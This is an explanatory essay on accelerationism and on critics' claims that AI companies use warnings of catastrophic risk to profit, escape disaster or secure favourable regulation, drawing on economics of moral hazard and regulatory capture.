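# Accelerationism and the claim that catastrophic AI risk is used to justify concentrating wealth and power

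## Accelerationism, catastrophic risk and the accusation in dispute

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological or economic change. The word began as a critic's label for a strain of anti-capitalist theory, and a pro-AI movement in Silicon Valley now calls itself by a version of it. In arguments about artificial intelligence, critics also apply the word to people who build advanced AI as fast as they can while warning that it could kill everyone. This criticism comes with a broader accusation that talk of catastrophe helps a small number of companies and investors gather wealth and power. Some who make this accusation think the catastrophe could really happen, while others think it is a sales pitch.

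The accusation is against the companies that develop the most capable AI models and against their founders, executives and main investors. The obvious examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or human extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence with the help of more than 100 experts, under a mandate from the countries that attended an AI safety summit at Bletchley in England. IISD's short summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists three categories of risk: malicious use, from ordinary crime to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats; malfunctions, including a possible loss of human control over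 the systems; and systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market or to human autonomy. Many of these harms would not be catastrophic by the definition above, but a pandemic designed with an AI's help could be, and so could an AI system that nobody was able to stop.

California's lawmakers set a much lower threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists developing, storing, using and deploying a model among the activities that could create such a risk. A guide by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes the scenarios legislators had in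 mind: a model that helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, one that commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control.

SB 53's threshold of fifty people is far below human extinction. A reader can therefore think the law sensible and extinction far-fetched, and a critic who refutes the case for extinction still has to address the law separately.

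### The 2023 extinction statement

Risk warnings are public statements, by anyone, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics and defenders both repeatedly cite the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, including the chief executives of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety pointed out that none of Meta's leaders had signed.

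Signing the sentence committed people to very little, because it doesn't propose a law, limit anyone's work or set a deadline. Two months earlier, executives of the major AI companies had not signed an open letter calling for AI developers to pause for six months, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported. Musk did sign the letter, and reports soon followed that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

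Suspicion followed within hours. In the same Los Angeles Times article, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation, and the reporter recalled that Facebook had once asked for rules and was then included in the discussions where officials wrote them. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the paper, had already argued in March that doomsaying was good marketing for someone in Altman's position.

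The suspicion of self-interest fits some signatories better than others. Altman had a product to promote. But Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben ran no AI company. The charge can therefore apply only to the people building AI. It cannot explain why people with nothing to sell issue the same warning, and it has no bearing on whether the warning is right.

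### Where the word "accelerationism" comes from

The word "accelerationism" occurs in a 1967 science fiction novel by Roger Zelazny, but the critic Benjamin Noys introduced it to political theory in his 2010 book, *The Persistence of the Negative*. In *Days of Phuture Past*, Noys recalls introducing it "as a critical intervention". He was criticizing some theorists' belief that capitalism's tendency to speed everything up would eventually break its hold on people if they reinforced that tendency enough. Noys thought it would not, and that these theorists had accepted capitalism's flattering picture of itself. *A Marxist heresy?*, in Radical Philosophy, recounts how others then adopted the hostile label as a positive creed.

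The thinker most closely tied to that creed is Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, traces the idea to an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx supported free trade because he thought it would hasten social revolution, and to the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who in 1972 recommended going further into the market instead of withdrawing from it. Land argues that capitalism works by positive feedback, in which commerce and industry drive each other's growth unchecked. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to correct the temperature when it drifts. On Land's account, capitalism has no purpose except its own growth, and humanity is "its temporary host, not its master".

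In their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the site Critical Legal Thinking, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but always in the same direction, and that the result is slightly better consumer gadgets. They proposed to keep the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had produced and use them for common ends, with economic planning and shorter working hours. They also warned that technology would never be enough without political action.

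Neither Land nor Noys accepted the manifesto's argument. Land replied that it rested on an artificial distinction, because anything able to keep acceleration going is capital. Noys found some of the practical aims attractive (left-wing think tanks, media reform, a rebuilt working-class politics) but hardly accelerationist. The underlying disagreement was about whether anyone can steer technological change, and for whose benefit, which is also a large part of the dispute over AI.

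The word "accelerationism" entered this dispute through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose followers favour building AI as fast as possible and reject most warnings of catastrophe. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its public debut to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", a pseudonymous user whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, many of whose members worry about extinction from AI.

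*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of the doctrine by beff, starts from thermodynamics. Beff argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and so favours life, then intelligence, then markets, which are themselves a kind of intelligence. People should therefore, on this view, let markets adapt freely to new technology and resist attempts to control it from above. Beff credits Land in a footnote, and e/acc plainly resembles Land's ideas, though it is much more cheerful. The investor Marc Andreessen added "e/acc" to a social media profile in 2023, which helped take the idea beyond a small circle online.

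Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, found that few people still call themselves accelerationists apart from e/acc supporters and far-right extremists. The extremists use the word to mean an unrelated strategy of destabilising society through violence.

### A creed and a charge

Andreessen and Verdon call themselves accelerationists, while Altman and Amodei do not and have signed a warning that e/acc's founders would call alarmist. Critics still accuse all four men of speeding up AI development, because each wants advanced AI built and has put money or work into it.

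The difference matters when the accusation is bad faith. A follower of e/acc who builds quickly is acting on a stated belief, though the belief may be reckless. Only someone who has warned of disaster can be accused of ignoring their own warning, or of never having meant it.

### Six claims inside one accusation

Critics usually present the accusation as a single claim. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues that the loudest prophets of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human thinking in every domain) are the people building it. He says they make themselves look indispensable by warning of extinction, justify unlimited spending by racing, and deflect democratic oversight by claiming a special responsibility. Together with what other critics say about bunkers and space companies, this makes six claims, any of which could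 be true while the others are false.

1. *The builders believe the risk.* A signature is poor evidence of this, since it costs so little. What people say in private, and what they give up because of the danger, would count for more.

2. *They increase the risk.* This holds if their work brings dangerous systems closer, or makes those systems less safe than they would otherwise have been. The comparison is with a world in which these particular companies had stopped, and nobody can observe that world.

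3. *They protect themselves.* A private protection, or hedge, is anything that reduces a person's own loss if disaster comes without making the disaster less likely. A bunker is the standard example. The worry behind this claim is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss or when one has insurance against it.

4. *They profit.* This is the least controversial of the six. O’Sullivan cites Microsoft's investment of $13 billion in OpenAI as a sign of how much money the prospect of superintelligence attracts. Profit has to mean more than a company's annual result, though, because a firm can lose money for years while its founders' shares soar.

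5. *They use the risk to justify their position.* The builders would have to cite the danger as a reason why they, and not others, should hold the money, the technology or the ear of government.

6. *Wealth and power become concentrated as a result.* Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military control into so few hands that others cannot check it. The difficult words are "as a result". Chips and data centres are so expensive that the industry might have ended up in a few hands even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

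O'Sullivan's own essay does not mention bunkers and treats sincerity as almost irrelevant. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and staff and investors forced a reversal within days. O'Sullivan concluded from this that the whole enterprise had always been about profit. The episode suggests that money and loyalty outweighed the board's authority. It is weaker evidence about what people believed, since an employee could fear AI and still think OpenAI was safer with Altman in charge.

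### Who accuses whom

There are four positions in this dispute. The escape argument, made by the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, is that AI builders hasten a disaster, profit from it and expect to escape it. The capture argument is that builders warn of disaster to obtain rules that favour them over competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are bent to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Accelerationists say that fear of AI is itself the threat, because frightened governments will give control of the technology to themselves and a few approved firms. The builders answer that someone will develop advanced AI whatever they do, so it should be people who take the danger seriously.

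The escape argument holds only if the builders are sincere, since a person who has made up a disaster has no reason to prepare for it. The capture argument can hold whether or not they are sincere, because a cynic can exploit a fear and an honest believer can support a rule that happens to ruin a competitor. Anyone who makes both accusations against the same executive therefore has to decide what that executive believes.

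Political labels are a poor guide to people's views on AI risk. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the debate into three groups and examine one text from each: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group that warns of extinction; Andreessen, for the accelerationists; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose scholars concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. The scheme is useful, but it does not easily fit Altman or Amodei, who share the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's fear of extinction and Andreessen's eagerness to build AI. Much of the hostility towards them, from every side, comes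 from that combination.

The overlap is clearest between O'Sullivan and e/acc. Both argue that fear of a hypothetical machine serves as an excuse for letting too few people make real decisions, though they would agree on almost no policy. O'Sullivan wants public or cooperative ownership of key computing resources, and wants developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it. The e/acc notes recommend free markets and warn that top-down control fails when the people in charge are corrupt.

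O'Sullivan's account and the capture argument differ over what AI companies gain from fear of catastrophe. O'Sullivan says that the role of humanity's guardian comes with "minimal regulation". Under the capture argument, the companies want more regulation, of a kind that small rivals cannot afford. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of extinction can benefit technology companies in both ways: it can encourage burdensome rules that lock in the advantages of large firms, and it can let those firms appear to welcome rules while they avoid regulation of their less dramatic products. They add that academics and campaigners can serve corporate interests in this way without meaning to, so a benefit to the companies does not prove a scheme. The two accounts predict different lobbying. A company that asked for licences on the most powerful models while resisting rules on privacy or copyright would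 fit both, but one that fought every safety bill would fit only O'Sullivan's.

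## The argument that AI builders hasten a disaster they expect to escape

In April 2025 the Guardian published "The rise of end times fascism", an essay by the journalist Naomi Klein and the writer Astra Taylor. The essay accuses very powerful people of preparing for the end of the world, "an end they themselves are frenetically accelerating". Applied to AI, this is the argument that the people building it are hastening a disaster they expect to escape.

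### AI in a book about the far right

Klein told Democracy Now! that she and Taylor came to AI by asking what holds together Donald Trump's coalition of the richest people who have ever lived and large numbers of working-class voters. She argued that all of them have given up on this world. In her account, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos invest in space, and AI companies will sacrifice the living world to build an artificial one. Trump's populist supporters imagine the nation as a bunker that shuts migrants out, while the Christian Zionists in his administration expect the biblical end times. She compares all this to the Rapture, the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else to the catastrophe. In the secular versions, people expect money or citizenship to save them. Klein added that these stories overlap but don't form a coherent agenda.

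Their book, *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, followed in September 2026. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), Taylor described an uneasy alliance of religious fundamentalists, tech accelerationists and ethnonationalists, each expecting their own group to survive the wreckage. Klein told Irfan and Ferber, in *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor*, that today's fascists live with planetary dangers their predecessors could not have imagined, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI.

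AI is therefore one of several threats in their work, and they associate it with more than one danger. According to Kirkus Reviews (2026), they charge Silicon Valley with abandoning its green policies to build data centres that burn fossil fuels. Klein, in *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, the page on her website that introduces the book, lists "job-consuming AI" alongside climate chaos as a way of making the world unliveable. In *They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them* (Alvarez, 2026), Taylor also pointed to technology executives who put the chance of their own tools destroying humanity at 10% or 25%.

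Money protects people from some of these dangers much more than from others. A hotter climate or a collapse in wages would leave survivors, and the rich would probably be the comfortable ones. It is therefore easier to believe that a billionaire plans to escape either of these than to believe that anyone plans to escape a hostile superintelligence.

Taylor made the accusation most bluntly to Hayes in *Traitors to the Earth*. She said these people know that what they are doing is devastating, do it anyway, and hope to grab enough wealth to insulate themselves. As evidence that they know, she said corporate America understands that climate change is real and has chosen to speed it up. She was more sceptical about AI. She called OpenAI's business a "labor disruption machine" and thought there was a lot of hype in the field, since an employer can use the threat of automation to hold down wages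 whether or not AI can do the job.

The case that AI builders know what they are doing is in one way stronger than the case Taylor made. The heads of three leading companies signed a public statement about extinction, so nobody has to infer their knowledge from leaked memos or from what a well-informed executive must have understood. If they meant it, they went on building something they thought might kill everyone. The rest of the accusation, that they expect to escape, is harder to support. Taylor herself called the belief in safe estates in New Zealand or Hawaii a delusion, but her argument depends on the builders expecting to be safe, whether or not they are right.

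Some builders also fit poorly into the alliance. Klein's example in The Intercept was Sam Altman, who in her account promises a digital god and a utopia while covering the world with data centres. But someone who accepts damage now for the sake of a future paradise is not obviously planning to escape. People outside the far right also fear AI. Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement, and Klein quotes him recommending the book as "a playbook" for progressives.

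### What five investors asked Douglas Rushkoff

The best-known anecdote behind the escape argument dates to 2017, before ChatGPT, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich* (2022). Rushkoff, a media theorist, was offered about half his annual professor's salary to speak at a remote resort on the future of technology. In *Survival of the Richest*, he writes that his audience turned out to be five very wealthy men from the hedge fund world, who asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis. One had nearly finished an underground bunker and asked how to keep authority over his guards "after the event".

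That question took up the rest of the hour. The men considered combination locks on the food supply, disciplinary collars for the guards, and robots to replace them. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards like family now, and running their businesses in the same spirit, so that there would be less chance of an "event". This amused the men, who wanted to know how to make a disaster less bad for themselves.

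The story shows that some rich people were frightened and preparing for disaster, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The men were investors, and their list of possible events included environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, a virus and a computer hack, but not a machine takeover. They also did not believe they could change the future, so they would not have thought of themselves as hastening a disaster.

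Pollen (2024), in *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse*, a review of the book that grew out of Rushkoff's essay, describes what Rushkoff calls the Insulation Equation, the belief that a person can earn enough money to be safe from the conditions that earning it creates. Rushkoff compares this to a car fast enough to escape its own exhaust. In *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, Rushkoff (2022) goes further, saying that in some cases the billionaires are accelerating the apocalypse intentionally. The five men's questions don't establish that. They fit better with his statement to KCRW that the rich know their products create so much waste and inequality that things will eventually break down. He also estimated there that the very rich put roughly 20% of their assets into a "Plan B".

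In *Left Behind*, the media and information scholars Roberts and Hogan (2019) explicitly connect this argument to accelerationism. They compare two groups who seem to look forward to collapse: preppers, who stockpile food and weapons for it, and followers of Nick Land, who expect capitalism to tear society apart and think nobody should stop it. In their view, the technological elite combines both attitudes and "may even welcome or initiate" a collapse through inaction.

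Much of their evidence is symbolic. They discuss Musk's SpaceX, a NASA Mars simulation in Hawaii, the sealed habitat called Biosphere 2, a National Security Agency control room modelled on *Star Trek* and Apple's ring-shaped headquarters, and they treat these as a "tell" that the owners have stopped trying to save life on Earth. Apple's headquarters is poor evidence of what its executives expect to happen to the planet. SpaceX is a better example, though a person could want a colony on Mars as a second home for humanity without having given up on Earth. The point about inaction is more useful, and it also applies to AI, which is not among their cases. A builder could contribute to a catastrophe without wanting one, by neglecting precautions because the consequences looked survivable.

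### Whether the builders know, believe or find it convenient to believe

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a different explanation of why people build dangerous AI, in which escape hardly matters. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticise. They argue that so many companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, because of a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance people radically), extropianism (an early organised form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that AI will improve itself far past human intelligence), cosmism (colonising and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (training oneself to reason better), effective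 altruism and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future).

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace much of the drive towards AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say the movement centralises power and uses the language of safety to evade accountability. They also object on engineering grounds, in the abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, that AGI is too undefined to be properly tested for safety, unlike a system built for a particular job.

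Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and the accelerationists, who think that unlikely, want much the same future: digital minds, immortality and the colonisation of space. They disagree mainly about the odds of dying on the way. Neither view requires a plan to escape a disaster. The accelerationists think the danger is small and the benefits enormous, while the doomers want somebody to make AGI safe.

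In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects to the label, calling TESCREALism a loosely connected group of beliefs and questioning whether the term is informative. The label is useful shorthand for Torres's own example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists. It is much less useful for describing an executive who has read nothing from these movements and wants to beat Google.

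The journalist Karen Hao also treats belief as a real motive. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) is an inside account of OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future* quotes her describing the book's subject as a scientific ambition turned into an "aggressive, ideological, money fueled quest". She told Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that she calls such companies empires because they gather economic and political power by dispossessing most of the world, and that the quest for AGI is a matter of faith. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she divided believers into those who expect utopia and those who expect destruction, and said both groups conclude that they must be the ones to control the technology. Her argument therefore explains how sincere fear can lead to concentrated power without assuming that AI builders plan to escape a disaster.

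Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the beliefs are mostly wrong and that the promised superintelligence, Martian cities and end of death rest on bad science. Mars, with its radiation, thin air and poisonous soil, is a worse place to live than Earth would be after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He thinks people in the technology industry hold on to these ideas because they are convenient. If every problem is technical, engineers should be in charge, growth never has to stop, and ordinary moral limits seem petty compared with the fate of the galaxy. His argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, since people can sincerely believe a convenient myth.

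These accounts predict different behaviour. If Taylor is right about AI builders, those who fear disaster most should be the keenest to protect themselves, and taking away their protections should slow them down. On the accounts by Gebru and Torres and by Hao, they would carry on anyway. Becker's account suggests that people's stated beliefs should change when their interests do, and Hayes says something similar of Musk, whose professed views have shifted considerably over the years. One company can employ all three kinds of person.

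### How protection can make acceleration pay

Klein, Taylor and Rushkoff describe a motive, but none of them works out how strong it would be. Economists have a simple way to do so. "Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection" (1972), by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (a different Becker), distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. Giving up smoking in bed is self-protection against fire, and installing a sprinkler is self-insurance. Similarly, a bunker is self-insurance, while research that makes an AI system less likely to go wrong is self-protection.

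Prevention and shelter also differ in who benefits. When a builder spends money on making AI safer, everyone becomes a little safer and the builder gets only a tiny share of the benefit, whereas the benefit of a bunker goes to its owner. Someone who cares only about their own safety will therefore tend to spend too little on prevention and too much on shelter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a builder gains 10 by accelerating, but that accelerating adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which the builder would personally lose 100. The added expected loss is 15% of 100, or 15, which exceeds the gain, so a selfish but rational builder holds back. If a protection halves the builder's loss to 50, the expected loss falls to 7.5, and the same builder accelerates. The danger to everybody else then rises by 15 percentage points, because the protection removed the builder's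 reason for caution without making the disaster less likely.

In general, accelerating pays when

G > p × L × (1 − s),

where G is the gain, p the added chance of disaster, L the builder's loss without protection and s the share of that loss that the protection removes. With these numbers the tipping point is a protection that removes one third of the loss. It doesn't have to be a very good bunker. It does have to be cheap enough, since at a cost of more than 2.5 it would use up the whole advantage, if the builder bought it for this purpose alone.

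The builder's reason for buying a shelter doesn't change the incentive, though. Suppose there is already a 20% chance of the same disaster from other causes, and the builder bought a shelter years ago because of it. Accelerating raises the chance to 35%. The extra expected loss is still 15 without the shelter and 7.5 with it. So having a shelter can make recklessness more tempting even to someone who bought it innocently, and owning one is not evidence of a plan.

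Ehrlich and Becker showed that ordinary insurance can encourage care if the insurer can see what precautions a customer takes and charges careful customers less. Nobody prices bunkers this way, so a bunker costs the same however recklessly the buyer runs an AI company.

Shares in AI companies can also protect the people building AI, without any need for a bunker. If AI takes over most paid work, people who live on wages lose and people who own the AI companies gain, and the owners gain more as AI takes over more work. This seems to be the most persuasive version of the escape argument, because the builders already have the shares and it doesn't depend on fantasies about Mars. It also fits the remedies in Klein and Taylor's book, which Kirkus Reviews says include strict regulation, redistribution of much of what the technology industry earns, and taxes on wealth, which would reduce the protection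 that wealth gives.

### Where the mechanism fails

A bunker would not help the builder if all of the added 15 points were a chance that everybody dies. The builder's expected loss would stay at 15 with or without one, and a selfish builder would hold back. If only part of the added risk were extinction, the bunker's effect would depend on the size of that part, as the same invented numbers show.

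| What the added 15 points consist of | Protection | Expected loss to the builder | Gain of 10 minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disaster | None | 15 | −5 |
| Survivable disaster only | Halves the loss | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| One third extinction, two thirds survivable | Halves the survivable loss | 10 | 0 |
| Extinction only | Useless | 15 | −5 |

Once extinction makes up more than a third of the added danger, a protection of this quality no longer changes the decision. Critics who make the escape argument therefore have to say which disaster they mean. The argument works for climate damage, mass unemployment, civil unrest and perhaps a pandemic, but it works badly for the risk in the 2023 statement, unless the builders wrongly think they could survive that too.

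A builder may also accelerate without any protection. Suppose the rest of the world would lose 10,000 in the disaster. Accelerating then imposes an expected loss of 1,500 on other people, which a selfish builder ignores. If the builder's gain is 20 instead of 10, it exceeds the unprotected expected loss of 15, and the builder goes ahead. An optimistic builder may go ahead even when the gain is 10. A builder who puts the added danger at 5 points, perhaps because competitors would build the same system anyway, expects to lose only 5. Removing the bunker would not change either decision. Moral hazard is still present, since other people bear most of the loss, but the remedy would have to make the builder pay for the danger to others.

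### Evidence from shelters, seat belts and banks

The nearest historical parallel is the argument over fallout shelters. Roberts and Hogan recall that on 25 July 1961 President Kennedy told Americans they needed to prepare for emergencies, including with shelters. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that civil defence would make American threats more believable, because a country that could survive a war could credibly risk one. Opponents of shelters feared this effect, since a government that expected its people to survive a nuclear war might be more willing to start one or let a crisis continue.

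The United States never built shelters on the scale needed to test this. The Soviet Union took civil defence more seriously, and in *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) the CIA considered whether this had made Soviet leaders bolder. The agency thought civil defence would not lead them to deliberately run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because they could not be confident how well it would work. This intelligence judgement about a closed government is weak evidence, but the reasoning is still relevant to a bunker that no one has tested against a disaster caused by AI.

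The evidence from road safety is better but mixed. In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars drove less carefully, so fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did. If he was right, occupants gained safety partly at the expense of people outside the car. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea on American seat belt laws. They found that the laws saved lives overall, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. The comparison with AI builders is limited, however, because drivers hardly ever make a fortune by driving badly.

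Bankers sometimes take more risks when someone else will cover their losses. Deposit insurance promises savers their money back if a bank fails, so they have little reason to care what the bank does with it. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where governments had freed interest rates and institutions were weak. Comparisons between countries are open to dispute, since governments that fear a crisis may be quicker to adopt insurance. But the pattern fits the moral hazard model, in which the danger rises when risk-taking pays well, somebody else covers the loss, and supervision is poor. A founder whose shares will soar if AI replaces most workers is more like the banker than the driver in a seat belt, and has better reason to trust that protection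 than the Soviet leaders had to trust their shelters.

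## The argument that risk warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

Other critics, who make the capture argument, think the builders' fear is useful to them now, because frightened governments write rules that the largest AI companies can both influence and afford to follow. On the escape argument, the fear becomes useful to them only when disaster comes. The capture argument draws on fifty years of economic theory about how companies gain from regulation.

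### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

The economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) disputed the belief that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits most from it. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which protects people already in a trade from newcomers. The gains from such a rule go to a few firms with good reason to organise, while the costs are spread across so many people that hardly anyone else objects. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the idea is now closely associated with it.

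Stigler overstated the case, as a fiftieth-anniversary article in ProMarket says. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman takes the milder view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. American drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large established firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business. A law on AI safety could similarly reduce a real danger while helping the biggest companies.

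*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might welcome an expensive rule. A large firm that tries to ruin smaller rivals by cutting its prices loses money up front, and faster than they do, because it sells more. If it can raise their costs instead, they produce less, and it can immediately charge more or take some of their customers, even if they don't go bankrupt. Regulation is one way to do this, as are exclusive contracts and advertising races. A compulsory product standard, for example, may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

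Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small firms, which accept that price and produce until one more unit would cost them more than it earns. The dominant firm sells to whoever is left. A costly rule is profitable for it if the rule raises the price it can charge for its present output by more than it raises its average cost. This happens when

ΔMC > ΔAC × [1 + d / (f × (1 − m))],

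where ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost and m is the dominant firm's share of the market. The letters d and f are the elasticities of customers' demand and of the small firms' supply, meaning the percentage by which each changes when the price changes by 1%.

Suppose the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1. The bracket is then 3, so the rule has to raise the small firms' marginal cost by more than three times the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. If customers hardly react to price, with an elasticity of 0.1, the multiple falls to 1.2. Companies therefore have the most to gain when their customers can't easily do without the product.

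Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety rule would be fixed. Testing a model, writing a safety plan and hiring lawyers cost roughly the same however many customers a company has, so they don't add to the cost of serving each new customer. They can still drive small rivals out or stop them from starting. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but the entire revenue of a startup that takes in $20 million. An exemption for small companies reverses this effect, because only the larger companies pay.

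None of this explains why voters would support such a rule. The economist Bruce Yandle offers an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared these representatives to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle thought businesses gained most from this kind of politics when there was a serious public concern to address.

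The two groups don't have to conspire or even meet. The Baptists may be entirely sincere even if the bootleggers profit, and that profit is not evidence that drink is harmless. Yandle later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but by then economists had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. He has also applied it to AI, in a Reason article called "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism".

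### Andreessen, LeCun and Ng on who gains from fear

Marc Andreessen (2023) brought the comparison into the AI debate in June 2023 with the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In the essay, the Baptists are people who sincerely think AI could destroy society, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if governments created a cartel of approved AI suppliers, protected from startups and free, open-source software. Andreessen expects the bootleggers to get what they want, and suspects that some of the Baptists are bootleggers too, because they earn salaries or grants by spreading alarm. Fortune (2023) reported that he expanded on the essay's parallel with Prohibition a month later, on a podcast sponsored by his venture capital firm.

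Andreessen dismisses the idea of machines deciding to kill everyone as something from the movies, whereas Yandle did not say that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Andreessen's dismissal needs its own argument, since a cartel could form around a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng made a narrower version of the charge in October 2023. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, and said that if their warnings succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Both were defending open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that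 anyone can run or alter the models.

The theory fits AI best in the case of open models. If a law made developers responsible for monitoring how people use their models, a company that keeps its model on its own computers could comply cheaply, because it already sees every request. A developer that has published its weights can neither monitor users nor take the model back, so it might have to stop publishing. But this inability to recall a model is also the main safety objection to open weights, so such a rule would look much the same whether its supporters wanted to reduce risk or to hurt competitors.

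Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), question the sincerity of some talk about regulatory capture and cite Andreessen and LeCun as examples of corporate figures whose accusations seem to serve their own interests. Andreessen invests in startups, and LeCun's employer was giving away its models. These interests don't make them wrong about capture, just as Altman's interest in OpenAI doesn't make him wrong about extinction.

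### The dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic. He was replying to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), an essay based on a speech, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published the day before. In it, Clark wrote that people can neither fully explain nor predict what AI systems do. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

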